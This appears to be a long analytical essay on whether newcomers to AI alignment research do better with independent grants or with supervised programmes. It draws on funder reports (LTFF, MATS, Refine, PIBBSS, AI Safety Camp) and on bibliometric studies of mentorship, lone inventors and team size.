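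Applicants also waited a median of about one month and an average of about two for an answer, while the fund promised on its website to respond within eight weeks. One manager explained that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the decision.

Linch Zhang, also a manager, advised rejected applicants not to give his opinion too much weight. He compared the process to college admissions and hiring, which are often very noisy, and saw reasons to think grantmaking was noisier. He suggested that people still excited about a project continue it in their own time or try other funders. That is sensible advice for someone with a salary, but it would have been of little use to Möhn, who gave up after two funds turned him down and his money ran out.

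Most of the fund's grants to individuals paid for a career change or a single project, and the managers set a higher bar for renewals. They asked all grantees to report how they had spent the money, but evaluated the work in detail only when someone applied again, so a grantee who didn't reapply might never hear what the fund thought of the results.

Joe Collman did get renewals. The fund supported his independent research in November 2019 and September 2020, and gave him another $35,000 in 2021. Gleave explained the 2021 decision in Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021* grant report. Collman had identified a new problem with AI debate and had an idea for improving the method. But he had produced little tangible output, and Gleave would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was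 high-risk, but warned that he would give more weight to concrete results next time.

Habryka also gave grantees freedom to choose their research directions. He recommended a $220,000 stipend for Alex Turner despite disagreeing quite strongly with most of the directions Turner had chosen. He thought Turner did high-quality work within them, and considered the grants to him among the best the fund had made in recent years. One of the earlier grants, for $30,000 in 2020, funded research on why AI systems might seek power. Habryka hadn't been excited about that subject, and Turner later wished he had left it sooner. When funders support able people regardless of topic, they protect original ideas but also leave those people to discover their own mistakes.

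### Where individuals can apply now

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. Other funders had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, and the LTFF's managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some grants, including those to individuals, also created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent organisation. The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor.

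That successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time, without an introduction, and typically makes grants of less than $150,000. But its staff are mainly looking for founders. They think the field has plenty of ways to find and train people, including fellowships and upskilling grants, but too few organisations that can employ them. If they are right, the organisations Gleave expected to catch up by 2027 haven't done so yet.

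Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets several donors consider the same applications and share the cost of the grants. He expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due in October 2026. Individuals can apply from most countries, although he has found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India. Rounds are meant to run every three months, with applications due two months before the recommendations, so an applicant would wait two to five months for an answer. Donors then have up to two months to pay. Some grantmakers on the platform can pay for urgent projects immediately, but other applicants would need savings or a job for up to seven months.

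Other funders offer smaller sums. Brooks's *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each for people and projects, with decisions planned within a month. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, and had a deadline at the end of October 2026. It strongly favours applicants who will regularly work in person at one of its sites, which would give an independent researcher some colleagues. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has a programme for academics and independent researchers, described on its page *Grantmaking*, but it considers only people nominated by established experts, which rules out most beginners.

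Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has offered independent researchers money for work on AI governance, including model evaluations and technical standards. The grants directory Granted AI lists that funding call as closed in January 2026, with more calls likely to follow. Dustin Moskovitz, whose donations Coefficient Giving handles, was expected to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round.

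Some of the largest sums are hard for a lone newcomer to win. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners have assembled £27 million for alignment research. In the first round, they received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and announced 60 grantees. General funds that welcome unusual individuals are at least as selective. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 awards from 654 applications across all causes.

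More money is available overall than in 2023. But funders seem less interested than in the LTFF's early years in supporting a beginner who wants six months to read and experiment, so a beginner would do better to propose a specific project.

### A good bet for the funder

EA Funds tells donors to expect most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. In 2023, one LTFF manager said that most of the expected value of small grants to newcomers came from the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and less from the work done on the first grant. Readers of Sempere's evaluation applied similar reasoning. One thought so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk, and another pointed out that his categories were compatible with a single grant having produced 99% of the value.

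Suppose a fund makes 50 grants, each with an independent 4% chance of producing a major result. The fund can expect two major results on average and has about an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.96^50). At the LTFF's average of $42,000 a grant, that would cost $2.1 million, which many donors would consider a bargain. But each recipient has a 96% chance of producing no major result.

A researcher with one career can't spread risk the way the fund does over 50 people. Someone who won five such grants in a row would have only an 18% chance of a major result, and would need 17 grants for an even chance. When a grant fails, the fund loses a fiftieth of its budget, while the recipient may lose a year at a higher salary, some savings and a good deal of confidence.

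The fund's 87% chance of at least one major result depends on grantees failing for unrelated reasons. Wentworth's claim that newcomers start with the same few bad ideas suggests they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared mistake makes all 50 projects fail, and otherwise each has an 8% chance of success. Each recipient's overall odds are still 4%, and the expected number of major results is still two, but the fund's chance of getting at least one falls to 49%.

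A recipient who cares only about the total good done should value a 4% chance just as the fund does, and might happily be one of the 48 who don't produce a major result. Even so, they should compare the grant with what else they could do. If all 50 recipients could have joined teams and had a 6% chance there, the grants would produce two major results where the jobs would have produced three. The field would be worse off, even though the fund would have a success to report to donors. This is presumably why Gleave asked whether an organisation would take the applicant. For someone with no offer, the alternative is an unrelated job or studying in the evenings, and the grant looks much better.

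Recipients can also gain from a project that fails. Gleave pointed out that employers are cautious about promising but unpredictable candidates, because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A funded year gives such candidates work to show, which makes them less risky to hire. Recipients may also learn new methods, meet collaborators or, like Bussmann, find out whether they enjoy research. They also get paid, although less than they could earn elsewhere. Habryka's starting point for stipends was industry pay minus 30%, plus an amount for the insurance and taxes that self-employed people have to cover themselves.

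These gains could easily matter more to a newcomer than the small chance of a major result. If each grant in the same example also gave its recipient a 40% chance of a research job they couldn't otherwise have got, 20 of the 50 people would get such a job and only two would have a major result. The 40% is invented, and the real figure is hard to find. In 2023 the LTFF's managers believed upskilling grants often helped people into useful work quickly, but they had not yet published results.

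Recipients can reduce some of this risk by choosing a project that leaves them with code or a write-up an employer would value even if the main idea fails, and by continuing to apply for jobs while the money lasts. Shimi's grant combined a year's funding, an experienced collaborator and a search for a permanent position, an arrangement that would suit most beginners better than a year alone.

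## What training programmes and hiring show

Training programmes give newcomers mentors and colleagues as well as money, so they are the field's closest thing to a test of what supervision adds. The test is weak because the programmes choose whom they admit and mostly evaluate their own results.

MATS is by far the largest of the five programmes in the table. Refine and PIBBSS aimed to get unfamiliar ideas from people with unusual backgrounds, and the Moonshot Alignment Program asked newcomers to try the hardest part of the alignment problem.

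| Programme | Participants | Length | Supervision | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 in summer 2026 | 12 weeks, often with 6–12 months more | A mentor and a research manager | 2024 survey of earlier alumni, with 72 replies (46%) |
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 3 months | The organiser, with feedback from peers | Organiser's judgement and a leaving survey |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 | 12 weeks | 14 mentors | Organisers' judgement and a survey of mentors, with 10 replies (71%) |
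| AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | 101 | A few weeks | A mentor for each team | Publication records, and a wider survey with 24 replies (about 10%) |
| Moonshot, 2025 | About 15 | Up to 5 weeks | Written research guides | Organiser's account |

### How MATS works

MATS told applicants in January 2026 that most fellows, as it now calls participants, work on their own project and settle its scope with their mentor in the first weeks. Mentors' styles vary, but every fellow also has a research manager, who helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. Fellows write a research plan and present a poster at the end of the 12-week programme.

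About three-quarters of MATS fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement and approval from reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading. MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy during this extension, which makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Fellows are never employees, since they live on third-party grants. A good deal of MATS therefore resembles independent research with an office, peers and someone to ask for advice.

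For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, up to $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. Applicants begin with a general form and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work then take assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors review the remaining applications, often with interviews or further tests, and MATS makes offers based on how mentors and applicants rank each other.

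Applicants to Neel Nanda's group spend about ten hours on a small research project and present what they found. About 32 then join a five-week online trial, and only some of those enter the full programme, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice.

In January 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that the latest round had accepted 4 to 5% of the people who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. The acceptance rate hardly changed for the next cohort, although it was MATS's largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to its *Summer 2026* page. In an unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) put the number of applicants at about 2,200, which implies offers for roughly 5%.

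Kidd said that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, or about three- to fivefold over three years. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise over three years. The two figures may start from different cohorts or count applications differently, but by either one MATS has become much harder to get into. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year to make room for more people, as it announced with its first autumn programme.

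### What became of the alumni

The most detailed figures come from a survey MATS ran in early to mid-2024 of people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or a closely related area, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. About 85 alumni didn't reply, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were still in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

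In January 2026, MATS said that approximately 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded an organisation or research team. Its website now gives 75% for people who took part before 2026, and reports more than 215 publications. The two percentages may cover different kinds of work, so the fall may not be real. Kidd explained that the 80% includes independent researchers with grants, so newcomers can't use it to see how many alumni joined teams. The 2024 survey is a better guide to that, and it found that independents made up more than a third of the alumni still in alignment.

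Supervised training often leads to independent research, at least for a while. Some alumni wanted this, including one who had about ten project ideas to pursue alone. Others had less choice, including one who had spent years applying for every AI safety job that fitted their constraints and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met at MATS had made all the difference.

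In the same survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research since starting MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Respondents could answer "possibly" while having a lot of doubt, and they were guessing what they would have done without the programme. Only 8% said that MATS had made the work much better.

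Respondents valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. Of those surveyed, 72% said mentorship was a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, and 82% said the same of the other participants. The mentors who helped least were generally inexperienced or had very little time. These results give some support to the idea that newcomers can get much of what they need from a good group of peers, although these peers had all passed a demanding selection and most were working in the same place.

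A few respondents thought MATS had left them worse off in some way. One, a machine-learning engineer, would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, and another came away feeling that they had no place in the field.

### Programmes that looked for new ideas

Most training programmes teach people to work on existing lines of research. Adam Shimi, whom the LTFF had funded to work independently the year before, started Refine, a programme at the London startup Conjecture, to produce researchers with their own agendas. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi argued that people who start alone have trouble getting any feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and beginners usually don't know any.

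Refine was a compromise between independence and supervision. Participants got three months' pay and a desk at Conjecture, but they didn't have to work on the company's research or on Shimi's ideas. They were to spend the first month discussing what the alignment problem is and what existing approaches assume. Over the next two months they would generate and test ideas, then settle on one promising enough to attract another six months of funding.

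Shimi wanted more people like John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, with agendas radically different from everyone else's. None of Refine's five participants met that standard, he reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to study more before working on alignment directly.

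Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on the usual websites and chat groups, so his applicants were alike in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on alignment immediately, could cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independence, had ideas of their own, and could change their minds when wrong. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. He would also have started the programme with a quick tour of current research and a lot of practice at finding flaws in how people understand the problem.

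Shimi didn't think Refine's three months had been wasted. The five participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said the programme had been more useful than whatever they would have done otherwise. Several established researchers told him that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. But he also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hard question of what to do about alignment to somebody else. He had a plan for tackling that question himself, and he ran no second cohort.

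Zero out of five is weak evidence about whether newcomers can produce original agendas. Even if each participant had a 20% chance, which would be remarkably high, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). Three months is also much shorter than the two years Byrnes worked before a first grant, or the five years Wentworth thinks most people need. Refine does suggest that freedom, money and a few months of feedback aren't enough to make beginners original.

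PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) solved part of Shimi's recruitment problem the same summer. It recruited people with graduate-level research experience in other subjects and paired them with alignment researchers. The 20 fellows included neuroscientists, philosophers, physicists, biologists and economists, though the programme too had trouble attracting social theorists. Fellows received $3,000 a month, did six weeks of introductory reading beforehand, and met at two retreats.

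The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship made a real difference to 12 people, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said it was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The main failing was that fellows had written too little down by the end. The organisers suspected that academics were saving their results for papers when a forum post would have got them criticism sooner.

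Fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure, and PIBBSS planned to admit fewer of them. This agrees with Wentworth's advice to learn something else first, and suggests that beginners straight out of university have little reason to expect a loosely supervised project to go well. The organisers were still considering a version of the programme with less mentoring, mainly because mentors are scarce.

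### Short programmes for beginners

AI Safety Camp admits people at an earlier stage. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, but the main evaluator, Sam Holton, investigated independently.

Holton's team checked the publication records of 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing before the camp but published on AI afterwards, not counting their camp project. Holton excluded those who had already done research in AI or a related field, which left 8 who had plausibly changed careers towards AI safety. In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the figure is 4 out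 of 249. The estimates range from under 2% to 21%, and Arb settled on 5 to 10%.

On that basis, Arb calculated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. A year of upskilling on an LTFF grant cost $53,000. This comparison makes the camp look cheaper than it is, because someone who leaves it determined to become a researcher may well need the year of upskilling too. Arb acknowledged that the two come at different stages. One commenter on the assessment had left a job, spent four months on a camp project and related study, gone on to MATS, and then worked independently for about a year.

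The Moonshot Alignment Program shows how quickly a lack of experienced people can undo a programme. In 2025 its organiser promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, expecting to share the work with technical colleagues. But the work needed someone who knew alignment, wrote clearly and had several free hours a day, and only the organiser qualified. Even at 20 minutes each, 300 replies would take 100 hours. Special software for ranking applicants took several more days, and the research guides required far more reading and mathematics than anyone had expected.

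The programme started two weeks late and was badly organised. About 15 of the 298 people who had signed up took part. The organiser wrote that it "went wrong a lot", mostly through avoidable mistakes, and resolved to promise feedback to only 50 people next time. Because the failure was organisational, it is very weak evidence about whether newcomers can do ambitious research. It does show that newcomers should find out who will give them feedback before choosing a programme over working alone.

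### How much a programme adds

If 80 of a programme's 100 participants get jobs in the field, its organisers can truthfully advertise an 80% success rate. But if 60% of equally strong people would have got such jobs without the programme, it raised the rate by only 20 percentage points, a quarter of the advertised figure.

A survey can overstate a programme's success rate if participants with jobs are more likely to reply. Suppose 80 of 100 participants have jobs. If 60% of them reply and only 30% of the others do, the organisers receive 48 replies from people with jobs and 6 from people without, and would report a success rate of 89%. According to the unsigned MATS analysis, the programme's 2025 alumni survey was voluntary and overrepresents successful alumni.

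The field may also benefit less than the participants do. If employers have a fixed number of posts, the 20 extra people hired from the programme take jobs that 20 others would have had. The field then gains only to the extent that the new hires are better than the people they displaced.

Comparing programmes with each other is also misleading, because some are much more selective than others. One commenter recalls that AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018. MATS accepts around 5%, so its alumni would probably do better than the camp's even if neither programme taught its participants anything.

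Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group. When MATS was still accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better, and that independent research was a worse option for them. He thought newcomers' realistic alternative to MATS was to apply for a grant, move to a city with many researchers, and hope a mentor answered their emails. Kidd knows the applicants well, but he also runs the programme, and he was judging their options rather than reporting what they did next.

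Somebody could run the comparison using MATS's own admissions. Its waiting list for summer 2026 had about 63 people, and those who never got a place could be compared with the 60 or so weakest applicants who did. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, groups of that size would give a margin of error of about 16 points either way on the 20-point gap, so a single cohort might be just enough to detect it. The result would show what MATS adds to the next best option, which for some people would be another programme.

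The two groups might be very similar, because selection at MATS is noisy. In three earlier cohorts, information from the application explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly because mentors rate only people good enough to be admitted, and differences in coding ability within that group may be too small to matter. Even so, a rejection from MATS isn't a reliable measure of a newcomer's ability. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before.

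### What employers look for

A programme can help people get jobs only if employers want what it teaches. In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The report sorts researchers into three types. "Connectors" link theory to experiment and start new lines of research, "Iterators" run experiments quickly and extend existing lines, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects.

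Employers mostly wanted Iterators, though organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more because they were running out of people who could manage. Hardly anyone was hiring Connectors, since small organisations typically form around one founder's idea and the founder needs help with it. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

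One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The organisations' answers describe the job market well, but they don't show whether the field needs more original thinkers. Wentworth would also expect these answers from teams that already have their own strategies.

The same interviews are discouraging for people who hope that grants will fund original work instead. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions that looked promising, rather than many speculative new agendas. An independent researcher who follows these preferences may end up doing much the same work as a junior employee, with less help.

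MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews, and described the results as impressions, not statistics. Technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors. Each supervisor can look after only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, so employers looked for people who needed very little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

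Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or knowing someone who had, ahead of interviews, credentials and even publications, because a bad hire uses up so much scarce attention. Some found that three months on a fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could try out more people.

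They also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it. Senior engineers were getting more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code because they couldn't see what was wrong with it. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. If they are right, research taste will matter earlier in a career than it used to, and a newcomer who only carries out other people's plans may be preparing for a job that is disappearing. Models have improved a lot since those interviews, so the change may already be further along.

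Nanda puts more weight on public work. He describes hiring as an uncertain bet on applicants who all want to look perfect, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. The best evidence is good public research. If a candidate's record is strong enough, interviews may mainly check that they can code and that nothing is badly wrong. He says it doesn't matter whether the work came from a prestigious PhD programme or an unknown independent researcher.

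Nanda agrees that references matter for qualities such as productivity, which are hard to judge in an interview. But he thinks ordinary references are mostly useless, especially in the United States, where people routinely exaggerate. They count for much more when the hiring manager knows and trusts the referee, and he sees this as one of the main advantages of a programme like MATS. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

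This puts people who work entirely alone at a disadvantage even when their research is good. They can publish, but nobody can say how they respond to criticism or whether they finish what they start. Collaborators can supply some of that evidence. The problem begins before the job market, since MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection for its programme.

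### Whether teams can take the newcomers

Organisations have been asking for more people for some time. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field, and with 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. It concludes that the talent is arriving and discusses what will happen to it.

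Kidd cited an estimate that the field is growing by about 25% a year. That is within the range Adam Gleave thought organisations could manage, but slower than the growth in applications to MATS. Kidd said some teams were growing much faster, with Anthropic's alignment science team tripling each year and FAR.AI doubling. At that rate managers have little time for each person, and he believed one person at Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them.

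Teams can't take more than a minority of the people who would like to join them. If 1,100 people work in the field, as a 2025 count suggested, growth of 25% a year creates 275 posts annually. If the true number is 3,000, it creates 750. Both figures include senior posts and policy work. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 alone, one of its three cohorts that year. The comparison is rough, because not all applicants wanted a job immediately, some will apply more than once, and people who leave the field also free up posts.

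Kidd thinks so many people retrain and then can't get hired because fast-growing teams need recruits who will soon be able to lead research themselves. Employers told him they had money and work to offer, but applicants weren't good enough. He advises many people to stay in academia and take a PhD, and notes that people who come to MATS with research experience do much better in the programme. University places are also competitive, however. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia "is not hurting for students" in AI safety.

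Most beginners, then, can't yet follow the advice to join a team. The programmes that might prepare them also look for finished work, and Kidd recommends independent projects as a way to produce it. A project of a month or two with a collaborator who knows people in the field would give a newcomer something to publish and someone who can vouch for them. A newcomer who worked alone for a year might produce a better paper but would have no one to vouch for them.

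## What large studies of scientists and inventors show

No one can compare whole careers in alignment yet, because the field has too few researchers and most of them started too recently. Social scientists have used decades of records from physics, chemistry and biomedicine to study mentors, solitary work, team size and funding. They mostly measure success by citations, the number of later papers or patents that refer to a piece of work.

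### What a good mentor adds

Outstanding mentors attract outstanding students, who would probably do well anyway. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this by studying mentors before they became famous. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They matched future prizewinners with scientists who looked the same on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank, until the year of the prize. Students choosing a supervisor could hardly have told the two kinds of mentor apart, so the two groups of students should have been about equally able. Both groups did go on to first jobs at similarly ranked universities.

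The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. These figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4 after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many coauthors the students had. The adjusted figures could be too low, because the adjustment included the students' citations, which a good mentor may have helped to raise. They could also be too high, because a mentor who has since won a prize is well placed to nominate former students for one.

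The advantage appeared only about ten years after graduation. Until then, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the others, with 28 citations a year against 37 in one comparison. If alignment works the same way, a survey of former trainees a year or two after a programme could miss most of what a good mentor gave them.

Everyone in this study had a mentor, so it compares better mentors with worse ones and can't show how people fare without one. It does give newcomers a reason to be choosy about mentors. Ma and colleagues suspect that the best mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to select a problem and frame a question, and much of that knowledge is research taste.

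### Leaving the mentor's topics

Students in the same study did best when they worked on topics their mentors hadn't studied and wrote only a small share of their papers with those mentors. This finding describes what people did over a whole career, after someone had trained them, so it doesn't clearly support working independently from the start. Scientists with good ideas may also be the ones who leave their mentors' topics, in which case leaving would not help anyone who lacked a good idea.

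*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists whose research moved a moderate distance from their mentor's had higher long-term impact than both those who stayed close and those who moved furthest. The study covered about 500,000 mentoring relationships in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and measured how far each student's papers were from the mentor's in the citation network. Many of the most successful scientists began in an area that was a sideline for their mentor and then developed their own topics. Those who wrote papers with their mentor very often tended to have lower impact, while those who worked with the mentor's other collaborators tended to have higher impact.

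For someone leaving a mentored fellowship in interpretability, the equivalent would be to work on a question the mentor had touched on but never pursued, perhaps with somebody they met through the mentor. However, Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so their results describe how people who stayed in science became independent and leave out anyone who tried to become independent early and had to quit.

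Newcomers who start with a mediocre supervisor may get another chance with a later one. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs, and found that the postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their later success than the graduate mentor. Here too, the sample excludes people who left before a postdoc.

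### One paper with a leading scientist

Even a brief collaboration with a prominent scientist is associated with a better career. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who started between 1980 and 1998. The study checked whether each researcher had, in their first three years, written a paper with a top scientist, defined as someone among the 5% most cited in their discipline.

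Among newcomers with neither an outstanding early record nor a prestigious institution, 27.2% of those with such a paper were top scientists themselves by the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Newcomers who were already in the top tenth for publications, citations and institutional prestige did equally well with or without such a paper, and more than three-quarters of them became top scientists.

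To make a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues formed nearly 4,900 pairs of researchers with similar early publications, citations and institutions. Only one researcher in each pair had worked with a top scientist, and these researchers received 18% to 37% more citations than their matches over 20 years, depending on the discipline. In regressions with similar controls, an early paper with a top scientist raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by only 14 to 19%, so much of the gap between 15.7% and 27.2% probably reflects which researchers got to write such papers.

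Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may choose the best students for reasons their data can't capture, though they think the collaboration itself is the likelier explanation. Newcomers who worked with one top scientist went on to work with more of them, so they may have gained introductions and visibility more than skill. That would still help someone looking for a job in alignment, where employers rely heavily on people they know. The study also covers only people still publishing after 20 years, so it can't show whether the early paper helped anyone stay in science.

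### Inventing alone

Many advocates of independent work accept that it fails more often but hope that its successes are bigger. Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming tested this idea in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), using more than half a million patents. They compared patents with one inventor to patents with several, looking at both the most cited and the least successful.

Lone inventors were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a particularly poor invention, especially if they didn't belong to any organisation. Singh and Fleming attribute this to collaborators having more ideas to combine and being better at rejecting the weak ones. Part of the teams' advantage came from their members' varied technical experience and wider circle of past collaborators.

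These unaffiliated inventors are probably the closest match in the large studies to someone doing alignment research alone on savings, and the result is discouraging. But other inventors may overlook a good patent from somebody without a company to promote it, and people who can't find collaborators may be weaker inventors to begin with. The data also leave out unpatented ideas, so if people working alone abandon more of their projects, their true failure rate is even higher.

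Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, accept that earlier studies consistently favour teams, but argue that the result depends on the invention and on the inventor's experience of collaborating. Lone inventors gain more from that experience than teams do, and with it they can outperform teams on inventions that are hard to divide into parts for different people to work on.

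Neel Nanda's work on grokking fits this description fairly well, since he did it between jobs, after training on a strong team. A mathematical theory of agency may be harder to split among people than a set of experiments. If so, the case for working alone is stronger for theorists, provided they have worked closely with others first.

### Small teams and disruption

Highly cited work isn't necessarily original, so people who want alignment research to find new concepts need a measure other than citation counts. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied one such measure, the disruption index, to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The index is based on the idea that later authors cite a paper without the earlier work it replaces, but cite both when the paper builds on that work.

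To calculate the index, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. Then

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The score runs from −1, when every later paper cites the new work together with its predecessors, to +1, when they all cite the new work alone. The numbers in this example are invented:

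| Case | New paper only (*a*) | Both (*b*) | References only (*c*) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper mostly replaces earlier work | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The paper mostly builds on earlier work | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| The first paper, with one popular reference added | 3 | 5 | 12 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the paper has the same content and the same eight later papers cite it, but its author has added a well-known reference. Three of those eight papers also cite that reference, as do ten papers on other subjects, so the score falls from 0.4 to −0.1.

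Wu and colleagues found that scores fell as teams grew. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small ones drew on older and less popular work. Most of the difference remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so original people's preference for small teams can't explain most of it. According to The Conversation, the pattern appears even between one author and ten. The sociologist John Walsh suggested there that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

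Evans thought funders should act more like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. "Most things are going to fail," he told UChicago News in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. Alignment funders have used similar reasoning for small grants.

### The dispute over the index

Critics soon asked whether the index measured originality or the length of reference lists. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that scores fall over time because scientists publish more papers and cite more references in each one. Teams have also grown, so this decline could make large teams look less disruptive than they are. After adjusting for the number of references and citations, Petersen and his coauthors found that disruption rose with team size, at least among teams of eight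 or more.

But they counted only citations from the first five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, got the same result with five years of citations, but found that small teams again did better with ten years or more. Papers by small teams take longer to attract attention, so a short window favours large teams.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running 320 versions of the analysis on the same data, varying the citation window, controls and definition of the index. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 versions and significantly less so in 38. They then kept the 60 versions they considered most defensible, all of which compared papers by the same authors, adjusted for citations and used windows of at least ten years. Small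 teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of these, and large teams in none.

But the difference was tiny. Each extra team member lowered the disruption score by an average of 0.0091 standard deviations, so going from two authors to seven lowered it by about 5% of a standard deviation (5 × 0.0091 ≈ 0.046). The gap between a typical author and one at the ninetieth percentile for disruption was 30% of a standard deviation, more than six times as large. Even if the index measures disruption perfectly, who does the research matters far more than the size of their team.

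Two papers reopened the argument in October 2026. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) analysed about 47 million papers and found that the average disruption score falls steeply as the number of references rises to around 30. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists were about as long as those of single-author papers, large teams scored as more disruptive. Deleting references also removes some of the earlier work that a paper built on, so Huang and Xie treat this as a test of the index and don't claim that larger teams cause disruption.

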